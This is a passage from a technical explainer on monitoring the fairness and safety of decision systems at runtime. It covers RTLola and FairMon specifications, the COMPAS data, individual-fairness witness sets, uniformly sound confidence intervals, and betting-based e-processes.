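A bank's lending would resemble the second process if the bank chose by lottery at launch between a model that favours group A and one that favours group B. Before the draw, neither group could expect worse treatment than the other. Afterwards, the bank uses the same model for every applicant, so the group that lost the draw remains at a disadvantage.

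Henzinger and colleagues earlier defined fairness by the expected value. They now define the value of a fairness formula as the limit that the averages observed in a run approach as the run grows. This gives 0 for the first process and +0.8 or −0.8 for the second. They prove that the two definitions agree when the system can always get from any state to any other. The definitions differ when a run can become locked into one part of the system, as it does after the single pick.

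In some runs of coin tosses, the share of heads never approaches a limit. For example, a run could have one tail, then two heads, four tails, eight heads, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. The share of heads is 2/3 after 3 tosses, 2/7 after 7, 2/3 again after 15 and 10/31 after 31. It keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds forever, so there is no long-run rate of heads for a monitor to estimate. Henzinger and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in a Markov chain with finitely many states.

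Under the run-based definition, a verdict applies to only one deployment. If a second branch of the bank held its own lottery, it would need its own monitor, and a clean record at the first branch would not show whether the second was fair.

### Reading a specification in RTLola

RTLola is a language for monitors that process streams of incoming data, and engineers have used it on unmanned aircraft. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, extended it with operators for probabilities and built a tool that plots the results live. With these operators, a check of demographic parity at the bank takes three lines:

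```
input g : Bool
input a : Bool
trigger abs(a.prob(given: g) - a.prob(given: ¬g)) > 0.1
```

The first line declares a stream g, which is true for each applicant from group A and false for everyone else. The second declares a stream a, which is true whenever the bank grants the loan. In the third line, "a.prob(given: g)" is the share of group A's applicants so far who got a loan, and the next term is the same share for applicants outside group A. The function "abs" removes the minus sign from a negative difference, so the monitor catches a gap in either direction. The word "trigger" makes the monitor raise an alarm whenever the condition is true, as it would be for the 200 invented applicants.

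As written, the trigger uses the whole history. An engineer can add a time limit such as "over: 30d" to each term so that the monitor uses only the last 30 days. The monitor then reacts faster to a change of policy, but it has fewer decisions to evaluate.

Small numbers cause trouble at the start of any run. If the first two women are refused and the first two men accepted, the gap is 1. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, deal with this by adding imaginary cases to the count. The operator chooses a prior, meaning a guess at the rate, and a confidence, meaning the number of imaginary cases that the guess is worth:

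estimate = (real successes + prior × confidence) ÷ (real cases + confidence)

With a prior of 0.5 and a confidence of 24, if the first two women are refused and the first two men are accepted, the estimated acceptance rate is (0 + 12)/26, or 0.46, for women and (2 + 12)/26, or 0.54, for men. The gap of 0.08 does not trigger an alarm. After 100 applicants of each sex, with 20 women and 50 men accepted, the estimates are 0.26 and 0.50, and the 100 real cases in each group outweigh the 24 imaginary ones.

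The 2025 study tested these settings on simulated hiring, with an alarm threshold of 0.1. A fair employer, which accepted every applicant with probability 0.5, set off no alarms. An unfair one, which accepted women with probability 0.2, set off alarms constantly from about the 85th step. The method is sensitive to its settings. In simulated allocations of university places with the confidence set to 80, a random draw set off 187 times as many alarms as a rule designed to equalise acceptance rates. With the confidence set to 30, it set off about 6 times as many. A random draw ignores gender, so its alarms came from chance differences among 100 applicants. The imaginary cases make such alarms rarer, but they cannot be used to calculate the probability of a false alarm.

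### Risk scores in Florida

In the same study, Baumeister and colleagues tested RTLola on real records from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. American courts have used its scores in setting bail and sentencing. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of scores given in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled black defendants high risk more often than white defendants. Baumeister and colleagues fed the records to a monitor in chronological order to see how soon it would have raised an alarm.

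The requirement was equalized odds with a threshold of 0.1. The monitor compares how often each group gets a high-risk label, first among people who reoffended (the true positive rate) and then among people who did not (the false positive rate). It tracks each defendant for 730 days after COMPAS screens them. It then adds to the group's totals whether the defendant reoffended and whether the score was above 6, which counts as high risk, and deletes the individual's record. Each rate starts from 100 imaginary cases, half of them labelled high risk.

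Monitoring false positives requires a two-year wait, because COMPAS predicts behaviour over two years and a prediction of reoffending can't be proved wrong sooner. Once the first results were in, the monitor raised an alarm in less than a month, and the gap in false positive rates stayed far above the threshold. But the first alarm would have come in early 2015, after the last screening in the data. Baumeister and colleagues argue that such tools stay in use for so long that the first two years matter comparatively little. The team also knew ProPublica's findings and used its cutoff for high risk, so the study measured how fast a monitor detects a known disparity, not whether an auditor in 2013 would have chosen the right requirement.

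FairMon's new operators shortened the true-positive half of this specification from 30 lines to 13. Shorter specifications are easier to check but can still contain mistakes. The FairMon paper gives a formula that compares people who reoffended, but the one-line trigger for equalized odds next to it compares people who did not. Each covers half of the requirement, so someone who copied only the trigger would miss a gap in true positive rates.

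### Moderation on Google Play

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision. FairMon can directly read the public database that collects these statements. Instagram alone files about 5.5 million records a day, and loading one day's records took almost two hours. Requesting only the roughly 380,000 records that one specification needed cut this to eight minutes.

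Baumeister and colleagues examined the Google Play Store's decisions from December 2025 and calculated the share made automatically for each day and language. For English and Italian the share stayed above 90% all month. For German it varied widely and often fell below 80%, except at weekends, when it came close to 100%. They suggest that the store may have too few fluent moderators in some languages and rely too heavily on automation there. Staffing could explain the weekend pattern, since people who review German content probably work Monday to Friday.

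In the data, the language of an item and the day of the week are associated with how Google handled it, but this doesn't establish whether anyone was treated worse. Demographic parity presupposes a favourable outcome, such as a loan, and it is unclear whether automated moderation is better or worse for the person affected. A human may be more accurate but slower. The mix of content may also differ between languages, and the records don't identify which decisions were mistakes. The platforms write the records themselves, so the monitor depends on their honesty.

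### Explanations for a gap

A gap in rates can have several causes, even when one outcome is clearly better. In a hypothetical example, a tool's high-risk label is equally reliable for two groups of 100 defendants.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk, and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Labelled high risk, but do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
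| Share of high-risk labels that are right | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 0.40 | 8/80 = 0.10 |

In both groups, 60% of people given the label reoffend, and the label identifies 60% of those who reoffend. Yet among people who do not reoffend, those in group 1 are four times as likely to be labelled as those in the other group. The monitor would correctly report a violation of equalized odds, but the alarm alone would not show whether the tool used group membership, whether the groups reoffend at different rates, or whether the records are biased. The records contain only offences that came to the authorities' notice, so heavier policing of one group would raise its recorded reoffending rate.

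A gap can also arise from people's own choices. Suppose one university department accepts 80% of its applicants and another accepts 20%, and both accept men and women at the same rate. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first department and 80 of 100 women apply to the second, with the rest applying to the other department, the university accepts 68 men and 32 women. The overall gap in acceptance rates is 0.36, although neither department has a gap. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

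Conditional statistical parity addresses the problem by comparing men and women within each department. In RTLola this means adding the department to the "given" part of each term. Somebody has to decide beforehand which factors are legitimate, and a bad choice can hide discrimination. If the university had steered women away from the first department, the comparison within departments would still show no gap.

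### Similar people, similar decisions

A bank that chose 60% of each group by lot and lent to them would satisfy demographic parity, but it would give different answers to identical applicants. Individual fairness rules this out by requiring similar decisions for similar people. *Fairify* (2022), a tool by Biswas and Rajan, checks neural networks before release against a version of this requirement: two people who differ only in protected attributes such as race must get the same prediction. A stricter version also covers people who differ slightly in other ways, for example by five years of age.

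Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built monitors for this kind of requirement. The operator chooses a way to measure the distance between two inputs, a largest distance ε at which they count as similar, and a largest acceptable difference δ between their outputs. The requirement is:

if distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, then difference(decision on x, decision on x′) ≤ δ

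The formula covers more than fairness. If x and x′ are images that differ by a few barely visible pixel changes, it requires an image classifier to give both the same label. Gupta and colleagues therefore call the general property input-output robustness.

For example, two loan applicants might count as similar if their credit scores are within 10 points and their ages within 5 years, regardless of which groups they belong to.

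| Applicant | Group | Credit score | Age | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 640 | 41 | granted |
| 2 | B | 700 | 30 | granted |
| 3 | B | 560 | 52 | refused |
| 4 | B | 645 | 44 | refused |

The monitor stores each decision. When applicant 4 arrives, it searches the earlier decisions for a similar applicant who got a different answer. Applicant 1 got a loan and differs from applicant 4 by 5 points and 3 years, so the monitor reports a violation and identifies applicant 1. Gupta and colleagues call the full list of such earlier cases the witness set and intend it for human experts to examine.

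The requirement applies to every possible pair of applicants, so one counterexample refutes it with no estimate or probability of error, and no later decision can change that verdict. Finding no violation proves much less. Gupta and colleagues show that a model can treat similar people differently without being caught, because the people who would have exposed it never applied. The verdict of a violation assumes that the same fixed model made both decisions. If the bank retrained its model between applicants 1 and 4, the pair shows that the bank was inconsistent over time, but each version of the model might be consistent on its own.

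The counterexample is often weaker evidence of unfairness than it seems. If a bank lends to everyone with a credit score of 650 or more and to nobody else, it accepts someone with 650 and refuses someone with 649. Any yes-or-no rule on a gradual scale separates some similar people in this way, so almost every lender violates the requirement somewhere. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty at such boundaries, which is one reason their monitor considers only the pairs that actually occur. The version of the requirement without tolerance avoids this difficulty, since a cutoff on credit scores never separates two people with identical scores.

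The witness set also does not show which of the two decisions was wrong, or whether group membership played a role. Applicants 1 and 4 belong to different groups, but the monitor would also have reported them if both had belonged to group B. The concrete pair is useful to an official reviewing the case, who can ask the bank to explain it.

Gupta and colleagues ran the monitor on three standard data sets about people. They took the models from two earlier projects, one by Ruoss and colleagues and one called CertiFair. Each project offers an ordinary model and one trained to be fair. The table shows the percentage of people for whom the monitor found a violation.

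| Data set | People | Ruoss, ordinary | Ruoss, fair | CertiFair, ordinary | CertiFair, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (credit) | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Adult (income) | 48,800 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 2.5 |
| COMPAS | 6,200 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 55.4 | 40.6 |

Training for fairness helped wherever there was something to improve, but one "fair" model still treated 40.6% of the people in the COMPAS data differently from someone similar. The percentages are hard to compare between data sets because each new person is checked against everyone before them, so the chance of finding a conflict grows with the number of people, even if the model stays the same.

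### The cost of remembering everyone

A monitor for group fairness can discard each applicant's data after updating its counters, but a monitor for individual fairness has to keep every past decision, because a new decision might conflict with any of them. A bank that monitors individual fairness therefore has to hold personal data on everyone who ever applied, including the people it refused.

The search also gets slower as the record grows. The simplest method, brute force, compares the new applicant with every earlier one, which takes about d × n steps for d attributes and n past decisions. At the end of the Adult data, with 15 attributes and 48,800 people, that is about 730,000 steps per decision. Brute force averaged 0.69 milliseconds per decision on a laptop and beat the more sophisticated methods on that data set. For images with 150,500 input values, it took 0.26 seconds per decision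 and 64 gigabytes of memory.

More sophisticated methods index the past decisions so that the monitor can skip most of them. Many such indexes cannot take in new entries one at a time, and rebuilding the index after every decision would be too slow. Gupta and colleagues therefore keep recent decisions in a small separate list, search it by brute force, and merge it into the index at intervals. Another of their methods divides the space of possible applicants into cells of width ε. If ε is one year of age, everyone aged 34 falls into one cell and everyone aged 35 into the next. Only people in the same or a neighbouring cell can be similar, so the monitor makes exact comparisons only with them. In a test with 10.5 million decisions, this method was the fastest when there were few attributes and ε was large, but it became the slowest as the number of attributes grew.

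A monitor could save more time with approximate search, at the risk of missing some pairs and wrongly reporting others. An operator can check a reported pair by computing one distance, but has no comparable way to find a missed one.

A monitor that searches only past decisions has no similar case to compare with the first applicant of a kind. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes a monitor that generates similar applicants instead, using the example of a university that selects students with the help of an AI system. Right after each decision, the monitor looks for a generated applicant whom the system would treat differently. If it finds one, the official learns of the problem while the application is still open. This method requires permission to run the system on made-up cases, which an outside auditor may not have, and a made-up applicant may combine attributes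 that no real person has.

### Choosing what counts as similar

Every verdict on individual fairness depends on the distance measure. If the operator allowed an age difference of only two years, applicants 1 and 4 would no longer count as similar, and the monitor would not raise the alarm. If the measure ignored age, more pairs would count as similar. The right measure depends on which differences between people ought to matter for a loan, which cannot be determined from the data or by the monitor.

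If the similarity measure gives enough weight to group membership, people from different groups never count as similar, and the monitor can't detect unequal treatment between them. Giving postcode a lot of weight can have the same effect in a city where the groups live apart. An operator who sees no alarms should therefore check how many pairs of similar people from different groups the monitor found.

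Another option is to compare each person with a fixed number of nearest neighbours, however distant they are. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) describes a general framework for such audits, which score each pair of neighbours and combine the scores into one result per person. This approach gives everyone someone to be compared with, but a person with unusual attributes may get neighbours who are not very similar. Who counts as a neighbour still depends on how distance is measured.

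An experiment with images shows how a similarity measure can mislead. Gupta and colleagues used a separate AI model to measure whether two pictures had similar content, then tested classifiers on pictures with artificial frost, fog and other damage. For most kinds of damage, the monitor reported fewer violations as the damage got worse, although the classifiers had probably not improved. The researchers suspect that the separate model no longer rated the badly damaged pictures as similar to the originals.

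## Signalling unfairness with stated confidence

After every loan decision, a monitor for demographic parity outputs an interval for the gap in approval rates, with a probability of error such as 5%. That 5% can apply to a single interval or to the whole sequence of intervals, and an operator who plans to act on the first alarm needs to know which.

### One interval or all of them

Let v be the true value of the fairness formula, Iₜ the monitor's interval after t events, and δ the accepted probability of error. Two definitions of a correct monitor are in use:

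pointwise sound: for every t, P(v lies in Iₜ) ≥ 1 − δ

uniformly sound: P(v lies in Iₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − δ

Nobody knows in advance which system a monitor will observe, so Henzinger and colleagues require the chosen condition to hold for every system in a stated class, such as all Markov chains of a certain kind.

Suppose 1,000 banks each run their own 95% monitor. If the monitors are pointwise sound, then on any date chosen in advance, at most 50 banks on average have a wrong interval. These can be different banks on different dates, so the number that have had a wrong interval at some time can keep growing. If the monitors are uniformly sound, at most 50 banks on average ever have a wrong interval, however long the monitors run. Every uniformly sound monitor is also pointwise sound, but the stronger guarantee requires wider intervals.

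### Errors on an endless run

Suppose a monitor watches a fair coin and computes the 95% Hoeffding interval from the first section after every toss. If the first seven tosses are all heads, the interval still includes 0.5. After an eighth head, the estimate is 1 with a margin of 0.48, so the interval starts at 0.52, and an operator who acts on the first alarm would declare the coin biased. A fair coin starts with eight identical tosses with probability 2/256, or 0.8%. That is well below 5%, but every later toss adds another chance of a false alarm.

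A monitor that runs forever is certain to make an error. If each head counts as +1 and each tail as −1, the monitor is wrong whenever the running total after t tosses is further from zero than √(2t × ln(2/δ)). The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about such totals, states that with probability 1 the total keeps returning to distances of nearly √(2t × ln ln t). For δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) stays at 3.69 while ln ln t grows without limit, so the total must cross the monitor's boundary again and again. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that this applies to pointwise sound monitors in general.

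The theorem gives no useful estimate of when the error will come, because ln ln t reaches 3.69 only after about 2 × 10¹⁷ tosses, more than the number of decisions any bank will make. In practice, the risk comes from checking often. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a commercial tool, Amazon SageMaker Clarify, that recomputes measures of bias on each scheduled window of live data and sends an alert when a window's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. If these are 95% intervals, the windows are independent, and the system is within the range, each window has up to a 5% chance of causing a false alert. The chance of at least one false alert in 20 windows is then up to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

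When an operator acts on the first alarm, the timing of the decision depends on the data, and the alarm will tend to come when chance has made the system look bad. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that traditional confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size fixed beforehand. A uniformly sound monitor's guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, including the time of the first alarm.

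### Margins for a fixed rate

Cano and colleagues give both margins for a single constant rate, such as the bias of a coin. The pointwise margin is the Hoeffding margin from the first section. The uniform margin comes from a 2021 result by Steven Howard and colleagues.

pointwise margin = √( ln(2/δ) ÷ 2t )

uniform margin = √( 1.1 × (2 ln(π ln t ÷ √6) + ln(2/δ)) ÷ t )

A simpler way to get a uniform guarantee is to divide δ among all the times at which the monitor could be wrong. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of neural networks, gives time t the share 6δ/(π²t²). The shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, so the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most δ. But the shares soon become tiny, falling to about one 26-millionth of δ at t = 4,000.

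Neighbouring times do not need separate shares of δ, because one more toss hardly changes an average based on 4,000. The monitor can instead divide time into blocks that double in length: toss 1, tosses 2 to 3, tosses 4 to 7, and so on. Toss 4,000 falls in the twelfth block. If block k gets the share 6δ/(π²k²), the twelfth block gets about 1/237 of δ. One inequality then bounds the largest deviation at any time in a block. This loosens the bound only a little, because the number of observations at most doubles within a block.

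Statisticians call this method stitching. The number of blocks grows in proportion to ln t, which is why the uniform margin contains an iterated logarithm. The term 2 ln(π ln t ÷ √6) equals ln((π²/6) × (ln t)²), which comes from giving block number k a share of 6δ/(π²k²) and then replacing k with ln t.

The table shows the margins for one rate with δ = 0.05.

| Observations | Pointwise | Uniform, growing blocks | Uniform, a share for every time |
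|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.282 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.094 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0032 | 0.0040 |

With these constants, growing blocks are worse for roughly the first 800 observations and better after that. Neither uniform method is far better than the other at sample sizes a bank might see.

But a poor choice of shares can make a monitor useless. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky's 2019 method also divides δ over time, but their paper does not state the shares, so Henzinger and colleagues compared their own bound with two possibilities. One is the 1/t² rule above. The other halves the share at every step, giving time t the share δ/2ᵗ. With halving, the margin never falls below √(ln 2 ÷ 2), or about 0.59, however many observations arrive.

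### A gap of 0.10 at the bank

Suppose the bank has approved 60% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B, with t applicants from each. The monitor calculates an interval for each rate and subtracts one from the other. Either interval could be wrong, so each gets half of the 5% error probability, which makes δ = 0.025 and ln(2/δ) = ln 80 = 4.38. The smallest difference compatible with both intervals is 0.10 minus the two margins, so the interval for the difference excludes zero once each margin is below 0.05.

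For the pointwise monitor:

√(4.38 ÷ 2t) < 0.05, so t > 4.38 ÷ (2 × 0.0025) ≈ 876

The alarm comes after 877 applicants from each group. In the uniform formula t appears twice, so the easiest approach is to try values. For t = 4,000:

ln t = 8.29

2 ln(π × 8.29 ÷ √6) = 2 ln 10.64 = 4.73

√(1.1 × (4.73 + 4.38) ÷ 4,000) = 0.05005

This is slightly too large, and the margin falls below 0.05 at t = 4,010. Growing blocks account for only part of the increase from 877 to about 4,010. Without the 4.73, the formula would still require about 1,930 applicants per group, because its leading constant is 1.1, compared with 1/2 in the pointwise formula. A sharper uniform bound could therefore save a lot of time.

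The same calculation for other observed gaps gives these approximate numbers of applicants per group:

| Observed gap | Pointwise | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 220 | 960 |
| 0.10 | 880 | 4,010 |
| 0.05 | 3,510 | 16,600 |
| 0.02 | 21,900 | 107,600 |

The 200 invented applicants in the first section had a gap of 0.16. With 100 people in each group, even the pointwise margin is 0.148 for each group, so the interval for the gap runs from −0.14 to 0.46. A real bank with these figures could be treating the groups equally or even favouring group B.

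A bank can use less data if it checks on a schedule fixed in advance instead of after every decision. If it checks once a month for a year, 24 intervals could be wrong, one per group and month, so each gets δ = 0.05/24. The Hoeffding margin then falls below 0.05 after about 1,370 applicants per group, roughly a third of what the uniform monitor needs. The guarantee covers only those twelve checks, so it would not cover an extra check prompted by a complaint in a newspaper.

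### One stream of samples for the whole formula

The calculation above builds an interval for each rate and then combines them, as Albarghouthi and Vinitsky do. Henzinger and colleagues instead turn the trace into a series of independent samples of the whole formula. For demographic parity, the monitor records a 1 or a 0 for each applicant, depending on whether the bank granted the loan. It pairs the first record from group A with the first from group B, the second with the second, and so on, and subtracts. Take the trace from the previous section:

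A, granted, B, refused, A, refused, A, granted, B, granted

Group A's records are 1, 0, 1 and group B's are 0, 1. The first pair gives 1 − 0 = 1 and the second gives 0 − 1 = −1. The third record from group A waits for a partner. Each difference has an expected value equal to the true gap, and the differences are independent of each other, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average. They range from −1 to 1, twice the width of a single record's range, which doubles the margin. But there is now only one interval that can be wrong, and it gets the full δ of 0.05:

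2 × √(ln 40 ÷ 2t) < 0.10, so t > 737.8

A pointwise monitor of this kind detects the gap of 0.10 after 738 applicants per group instead of 877. The advantage grows with the length of the formula. For a sum of ten rates, ten separate intervals would each use a tenth of δ, and the combined interval would be about 27% wider than one for the whole sum. Separate intervals also ignore links between the terms. If the bank offers each applicant either a small loan or a large loan, the probabilities of getting each cannot add to more than 1, but the sum of their separate intervals can include values above 1.

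Henzinger and colleagues state that their method is always at least as accurate as the older one. Their published comparison uses sums of probabilities that all start from the same state, so every term has the same number of observations. But groups of applicants can differ in size, which leaves many records from the larger group unpaired. If group A has nine times as many applicants as group B, pairing still needs 738 applicants from group B. Separate intervals need only about 390, because group A's rate is already known quite precisely. Under the pointwise bounds, separate intervals are better once one group is about 1.4 times as large as the other.

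Estimating a product of probabilities takes more care. Suppose a formula multiplies the probability that a group A applicant gets a loan by the probability that one is refused. If these are 0.6 and 0.4, the product is 0.24. But no applicant can be both accepted and refused, so multiplying two records of the same person would always give zero. The monitor therefore takes the two records from different applicants, which makes them independent. For equal opportunity, the product involves approval and later repayment. These are transitions from different states of the chain, so the monitor can combine their records directly.

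When a formula divides by an estimated quantity, the monitor again uses separate intervals. It rewrites the formula as a term plus a fraction, estimates the term, the numerator and the denominator with a third of δ each, and combines the three intervals. Suppose group B's approval rate lies between 0.39 and 0.49 and group A's between 0.55 and 0.65. The disparate impact, which is B's rate divided by A's, then lies between 0.39/0.65 = 0.60 and 0.49/0.55 = 0.89.

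Storing every unpaired record could take unlimited memory, so the monitor keeps only the counts and draws records at random, without replacement, when it needs them. This is valid because the order of independent records carries no information. However, because the draws are random, two copies of the monitor can give slightly different intervals for the same trace.

The method assumes that the lending chain's probabilities stay fixed, that every state recurs, and that the monitor observes each state. Unlike monitors for partly hidden systems, it does not need a bound on the chain's mixing time (the number of steps before the starting state hardly matters). Albarghouthi and Vinitsky's method covers only one-off decisions, but their specification language is richer and can express some individual fairness requirements.

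### Simulated lending and college admission

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on simulations of the bank and of the college with the entrance exam. One thread of a program generated events from a Markov chain, and another ran the monitor.

| Simulation | Formula | Arithmetic operators | Time per update | Registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased bank | Demographic parity | 1 | 13.0 microseconds | 15 |
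| Fair bank | Equal opportunity | 5 | 21.6 microseconds | 29 |
| College | Social burden | 19 | 53.8 microseconds | 46 |

Each update took 13 microseconds on a 2017 laptop, which could therefore process about 77,000 events a second, fast enough to monitor a lender. The 95% intervals, averaged over ten runs, were centred on the true values, which the researchers could calculate from the simulated chains.

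A fixed Markov chain generated the events, so the simulations met the monitor's assumptions exactly. The results therefore support the algorithm and its code but do not show how well the model fits a real bank. The researchers ran only the pointwise sound version and did not test the uniform intervals.

The team built a second, Bayesian monitor, which starts from a prior belief about the chain's probabilities and updates it with each event. Each update took 29.3 to 184.6 microseconds. With a good prior, the monitor reaches the true value faster, but its results varied widely with the prior, and its intervals often missed the true value. Its 95% is how strongly someone holding that prior should believe that the interval contains the true value, so a bank and its critics could start from different priors and reach different verdicts from the same trace.

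### Evidence as a running bet

An interval estimates how large a gap is, but sometimes an operator only needs to know whether the evidence against a particular hypothesis is strong enough to act on. An e-process is a running measure of that evidence, which the operator may check at any time.

The idea comes from gambling. A gambler starts with 1 euro and repeatedly bets against a claim, called the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the claim were true. The gambler's wealth can never be negative. If the claim is true, the expected wealth is at most 1 euro whenever the gambler stops. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α euros is at most α. With α = 0.05, the alarm threshold is 20 euros. Reaching it is evidence that the claim is false, no matter how often the wealth was checked.

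*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to safety. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a non-negative number to every state of a system, such as a robot's position and speed. B must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. The probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is then at most the value of B at the start. A robot that starts where B = 0.02 would have at most a 2% chance of ever leaving the safe region.

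When a neural network learns B from data, the conditions may fail in states that the data did not cover. They may also fail when the environment changes. Cao and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the certificate's condition on expected values still holds:

expected next value of B, given everything observed so far ≤ current value of B

At each step the monitor chooses a bet λ, observes the next state, and multiplies its wealth by

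1 + λ × (next value of B − current value of B)

Suppose B rises from 0.10 to 0.14 and the bet is 5. The factor is 1 + 5 × 0.04 = 1.2, so the wealth grows from 1 to 1.2. If B then falls to 0.12 with the same bet, the factor is 0.9 and the wealth drops to 1.08. Random rises and falls tend to cancel, but the gains from a persistent upward drift compound. Seventeen factors of 1.2 in a row would take a wealth of 1 past 20 and set off an alarm.

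The guarantee requires the monitor to observe the state at every step and choose each bet before seeing the next state. The bet can't exceed 1 divided by the current value of B, or the wealth could become negative. The certificate and the robot's controller must stay the same during a run. The guarantee doesn't require knowledge of the equations of motion or the distribution of the random disturbances.

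Any bets that follow these rules limit false alarms, but good bets find violations sooner. The simplest strategy always bets the maximum, so the wealth equals the current value of B divided by its starting value. Cao and colleagues' adaptive strategy bets more when B has recently been rising and nothing when it has been falling. They tested both strategies with α = 5% on simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states.

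For one valid certificate, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9% with adaptive bets and 4.8% with maximum bets, both within the guarantee. A second valid certificate set off no alarms. The researchers then made it invalid by adding a disturbance from step 100 onward. With adaptive bets, 82.1% of starting states had alarm rates above 5%, compared with 18.1% with maximum bets. For another certificate, which was wrong from the start, these shares were 79.0% with adaptive bets and 24.0% with maximum bets.

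An alarm here means that the certificate is no longer supported, but the system may still be safe. In a test with stricter early thresholds, about 47% of the disturbed system's runs set off an alarm, yet none became unsafe. Runs can also become unsafe without an alarm, because a valid certificate that starts at 0.02 allows up to 2% of them to do so.

The team also monitored a robot arm whose controller, a neural network, turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. Without intervention, the arm left the permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. With an alarm that could stop the arm, it left in 19. In some of these 19 runs, it left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to raise the alarm. The faults also prevented the arm from completing most of its tasks, and stopping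 it did not help. It completed its task in 12 faulty runs without the alarm and in 10 with it.

For this test the researchers lowered the alarm threshold early in each run to get faster warnings. By the paper's formula, this raises the bound on false alarms from the nominal α of 10% to about 27%, though no fault-free run set off an alarm. With the ordinary threshold, which keeps the 10% guarantee, 40 of the 180 faulty runs left the workspace.

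Wealth resets to 1 at the start of each run, so the guarantee applies to each run separately. At α = 5%, a robot with a valid certificate could average five false alarms in 100 runs. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 100 runs at or below 5%, the operator could set α to 0.05% for each run, which raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000.

### Betting against a fair bank

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses the same approach to audit classifiers. In the simplest version for the bank, each pair of records described above multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ × (A's record − B's record). If the bank approves both groups at the same rate, the expected difference is zero and the bet is fair.

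Suppose the true rates are 0.6 and 0.5. In 30% of pairs only the person from group A gets a loan, in 20% only the person from group B does, and in the rest the wealth stays the same. The best constant bet is λ = 0.2, and the logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

0.3 × ln 1.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0101 per pair

An auditor who does not know in advance which group the bank favours can put half the money on each possibility. The winning half must then grow 40-fold for the total to reach 20, which takes about ln 40 ÷ 0.0101, or roughly 370 pairs. The uniform intervals needed about 4,010 applicants per group for a gap of the same size. A real auditor would need more than 370 pairs, because they would have to learn a good λ from the data. But much of the difference is real, because the intervals have to allow for the largest variance the records could have, and they are used to estimate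 the size of the gap, which is harder than detecting it.

Chugg and colleagues' methods also allow for changes in the model or the population. The bet against the bank remains fair if approval rates change over time, as long as they stay equal for the two groups. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses related measures of evidence to check whether a lender's risk scores still separate good loans from bad ones. Defaults can rise in a recession even if the scores are as informative as before. The paper's monitor therefore takes each month's number of defaults as given and tests only whether they fell on the loans that the scores would predict.

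### What silence means

Suppose the rules allow a gap of up to 0.10 in either direction. The monitor raises an alarm only when its whole interval lies outside that tolerance, so several quite different intervals trigger no alarm.

| Interval for the gap | Alarm | Conclusion at the stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.14 to 0.46 | no | The evidence is insufficient, and the gap may be zero or far above the tolerance |
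| 0.02 to 0.08 | no | The groups are treated differently, but the gap is below the tolerance |
| −0.03 to 0.03 | no | The bank may be treating the groups equally, and any gap is at most 0.03 |
| 0.12 to 0.20 | yes | The gap is above the tolerance |

An operator who sees only whether there is an alarm cannot distinguish the first three rows, so the monitor has to report the interval as well. Even in the third row, the gap may not be exactly zero. Data can show at most that it is smaller than a stated tolerance.

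To show compliance, the whole interval must lie inside the tolerance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses this kind of rule, certifying a result only once the relevant end of the interval has passed the required value. For the bank, if the observed gap is exactly zero, the two margins must add up to less than 0.10, as in the earlier calculation for a gap of 0.10. This takes about 4,010 applicants per group with the uniform monitor. Before then, the absence of an alarm does not prove compliance, however equal the approval rates look. If the observed gap is 0.05, the margins must add up to less than 0.05, which takes about 16,600 applicants per group.

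A low reading on an e-process is even easier to misread. If the gambler has won nothing, the claim may be true, but the bets may also have been poor or the run too short. Cao and colleagues warn that a low alarm rate does not establish that a certificate is valid. An operator who wants evidence of fairness has to reverse the test and bet against the hypothesis that the gap exceeds the tolerance. If the gambler wins enough on that bet, the operator can conclude that the gap is within the tolerance.

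A monitor takes longest to reach a verdict when a group is small. If only 40 people from group B apply each month, reaching 4,010 takes more than eight years, and the bank will probably have changed its model by then. An auditor who can query the model directly doesn't have to wait for applicants. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes such an audit. It draws test cases one at a time from a fixed pool and aims to decide, with as few queries as possible, whether the model meets a chosen tolerance. The verdict applies to the people in the pool, who may differ from those who apply.

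## When the system is partly hidden or keeps changing

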